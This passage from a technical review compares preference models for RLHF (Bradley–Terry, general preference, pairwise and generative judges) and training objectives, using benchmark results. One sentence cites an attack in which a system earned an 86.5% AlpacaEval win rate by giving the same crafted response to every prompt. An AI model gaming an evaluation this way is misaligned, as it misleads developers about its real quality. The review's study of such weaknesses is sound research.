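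Zhang and colleagues then used each preference model to train Llama 3 8B with two algorithms, self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and their own general preference optimization (GPO). Both algorithms sample several responses, compare each with the others, and raise the probability of those that do well on average. Because only the preference model changed, the experiment is close to a fair test, but language models rather than people judged the results. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds of training, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled rate estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

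| Preference model size and algorithm | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Increase in length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

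Over all three rounds, the GPM raised the ordinary win rate in all 12 comparisons but lowered the length-controlled rate in 10 of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer. But the system with the longest answers scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while its Bradley–Terry counterpart scored 8.26. When Zhang and colleagues modified GPO to adjust for length, the two preference models gave almost identical length-controlled rates after one round (45.55% for the GPM and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry).

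Huang and colleagues report that their combined model beats both Bradley–Terry and the GPM on RewardBench 2, by 1.23% with Gemma 2B. A policy trained with the combined model also had a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval, well above policies trained by SPPO with either of the other models. But that policy was trained with a new algorithm, which starts with the scores and gradually adds the cyclic part, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the preference model.

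### Pairwise models and judges that reason

Other studies compare Bradley–Terry rewards with networks that read both responses, or with generative judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists DeepSeek's results with 27-billion-parameter models. PPE has one set of pairs based on human preferences and another based on correct answers, and RMB is the reward-model benchmark mentioned earlier.

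| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average without RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| Pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| Generative judge | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 64.5 |

The pairwise model leads Bradley–Terry by 5.4 points on RewardBench but trails it by an average of 1.4 points on the other benchmarks. The last column leaves out RewardBench because some of its test material is known to have leaked into training data. Among nine public models in the same paper, a scalar reward model from Skywork has the highest RewardBench score (93.8) and the lowest average on the other benchmarks (57.8). Therefore, the GPM's gain on RewardBench is weak evidence of a better preference model.

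In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of preference model from the same base models. A pairwise model sometimes beat Bradley–Terry on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data but always did worse on instruction following and mathematics. Generative judges that were rewarded for each correct verdict did substantially worse than Bradley–Terry.

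BTPO adds reasoning but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. The model reasons about each response separately, then estimates the probability p that the answer to "Is this response good?" is yes. The probability of preferring A to B is p_A/(p_A + p_B), so log p is an ordinary Bradley–Terry score. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on mathematics was 81.6% with BTPO and 77.2% with the standard reward. The Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, and removing this weight reduced accuracy to 62.1%.

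This suggests that a better scoring function can help more than a different way of combining scores, which fits the view that the reward class is the weaker assumption. The result may overstate BTPO's advantage, because Feng and colleagues tested the rival judges without supervised fine-tuning or majority voting, both of which such judges often rely on. However, a published judge that had been fine-tuned still did worse than BTPO on all three tasks.

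### Nash training, DPO and fresh data

Comparisons of training objectives often keep the preference model fixed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B with online DPO, online IPO, and Nash Prox, a practical method for approaching the Nash policy. All three learned from the same pairwise judge, and a larger Gemma model compared their responses. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time (±1.7 points), but online DPO beat online IPO. All three beat the starting model at least 93% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the objective. According to the paper, Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its additional regularization, which may explain its lead over online IPO.

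*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the same preference model to guide training and to judge the final comparisons. In those comparisons, one trained policy consistently beats another directly but beats the starting model less often than the other does. A single score per policy can't explain both results. However, because the judge is a trained network, the experiment doesn't measure how well the methods satisfy people.

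Nash methods can also lose most of their distinctive features when researchers adapt them to language models. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In theory, the average of the method's policies approaches the Nash policy. In practice, it samples responses from the current policy, has an annotator model rate each one along with a stronger model's answer, and trains on pairs with clearly different ratings. Tsai and colleagues describe this as an iterative form of DPO with the same loss. Since each response gets a single rating, the pairs for a prompt can't form a preference cycle.

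Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's answers, removing pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that GPT-4o won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Much of the gain therefore depends on which pairs the method trains on. Every figure comes from a single run, and GPT-4o both supplied the stronger answers and judged the results. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favor systems trained on the judges' own output.

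DPO and reward-based RLHF can perform differently even though both assume Bradley–Terry. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a comparison in which proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The paper suggests that PPO benefits from training on the policy's own new responses, while DPO fits a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues cite studies that give the same explanation and others that attribute the difference to DPO's limited ability to represent the reward, neither of which involves cyclic preferences.

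The starting model can matter even more. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), DPO applied to Qwen's instruction-tuned model won 46.9% of decisive comparisons with that model. Fine-tuning Qwen on example answers before applying DPO raised the win rate to 82.0%, but fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%. If an experiment changes both the starting model and the preference model, researchers could easily attribute the gain to the wrong one.

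### Reward models in 2026

Scalar Bradley–Terry rewards are still widely used in RLHF, according to *IRPM* (2026). For mathematics and code, developers can often check responses automatically and reward correct ones without a preference model.

Generative judges are the main newer alternative for tasks without checkable answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream way to train them as reinforcement learning on preference labels, with the judge rewarded when its verdict matches the label. A judge that reads two responses at once could represent cycles, but using it during training takes a lot of compute. If the policy produces 16 responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, each with its own written reasoning. *IRPM* therefore trains a judge on pairs but has it score responses one at a time, which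 again gives each response a single number.

Generative judges choose between only two verdicts, so they can often pick the right response for a bad reason, and no preference formula addresses this. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They used a language model to compare the critiques with human ones, so the percentages are approximate. When they also rewarded judges for making the same main criticisms as people, the judges' verdicts became more accurate.

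### Errors that a new preference model leaves in place

Consistent mistakes by annotators may be the hardest errors to fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the correct answer by about 4,800. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always chooses the wrong answer over the correct one. Separate rewards for different annotators don't help if they all make the same mistake. Developers need better-informed annotators or a way to check the answer.

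Spurious features such as length cause a similar problem, because a more flexible model can learn them too. The longer answers that the GPM produced are consistent with this, although they might also reflect real preferences. Benchmarks can also reward spurious features. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack in which a system gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

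Random label noise limits every method, but especially flexible models. Suppose annotators compare all pairs among ten equally good responses, with n labels per pair. Estimating each pair separately gives log-odds with a variance of about 4/n. Bradley–Terry also uses the labels on the other pairs, which reduces the variance to about 0.8/n. The separate estimate is better only if the Bradley–Terry log-odds would be off by more than √(3.2/n) even with unlimited data. With ten labels per pair, that threshold is 0.57, the difference between a 50% and a 64% preference. With 100 labels, it is 0.18, or 50% versus 54%. These thresholds don't apply directly to neural networks, which share information across prompts, but the same trade-off exists.

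Distribution shift is harder to separate from misspecification. When the preference model is misspecified, the fitted reward depends on which pairs annotators compare, so collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct the reward on those responses without replacing the Bradley–Terry model. Some of the benefit of fresh data may therefore come from reducing the effects of misspecification.

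### How each side can answer the experiments

Critics of Bradley–Terry can object that the usual benchmarks couldn't show the advantage of a better preference model. RewardBench treats one response in each pair as correct, so modeling disagreement doesn't raise a model's score. Win rates average over many prompts, which can hide cyclic preferences among responses to a single prompt. A pairwise model's low score may also reflect a poor network or too little data rather than a flaw in the pairwise approach.

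Defenders of Bradley–Terry can reply that more flexible models can overfit. When each comparison is labeled only once, the labels can form cycles by chance, and a flexible model can learn these cycles as if they were real preferences. On Arena votes, as noted earlier, flexible models gained almost nothing over Bradley–Terry.

Researchers could test both arguments with a human dataset like the one proposed earlier for detecting cycles, as long as it included prompts that divide people. They would train scalar and pairwise models on the same labels, once with a fixed dataset and once with fresh comparisons, and repeat the training with some labels randomly flipped. If the pairwise model's advantage disappeared with fresh comparisons, the scalar model's main problem would be coverage. If the advantage remained, and was largest on prompts where the labels clearly violate the product rule, the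 Bradley–Terry assumption would be limiting the trained system.
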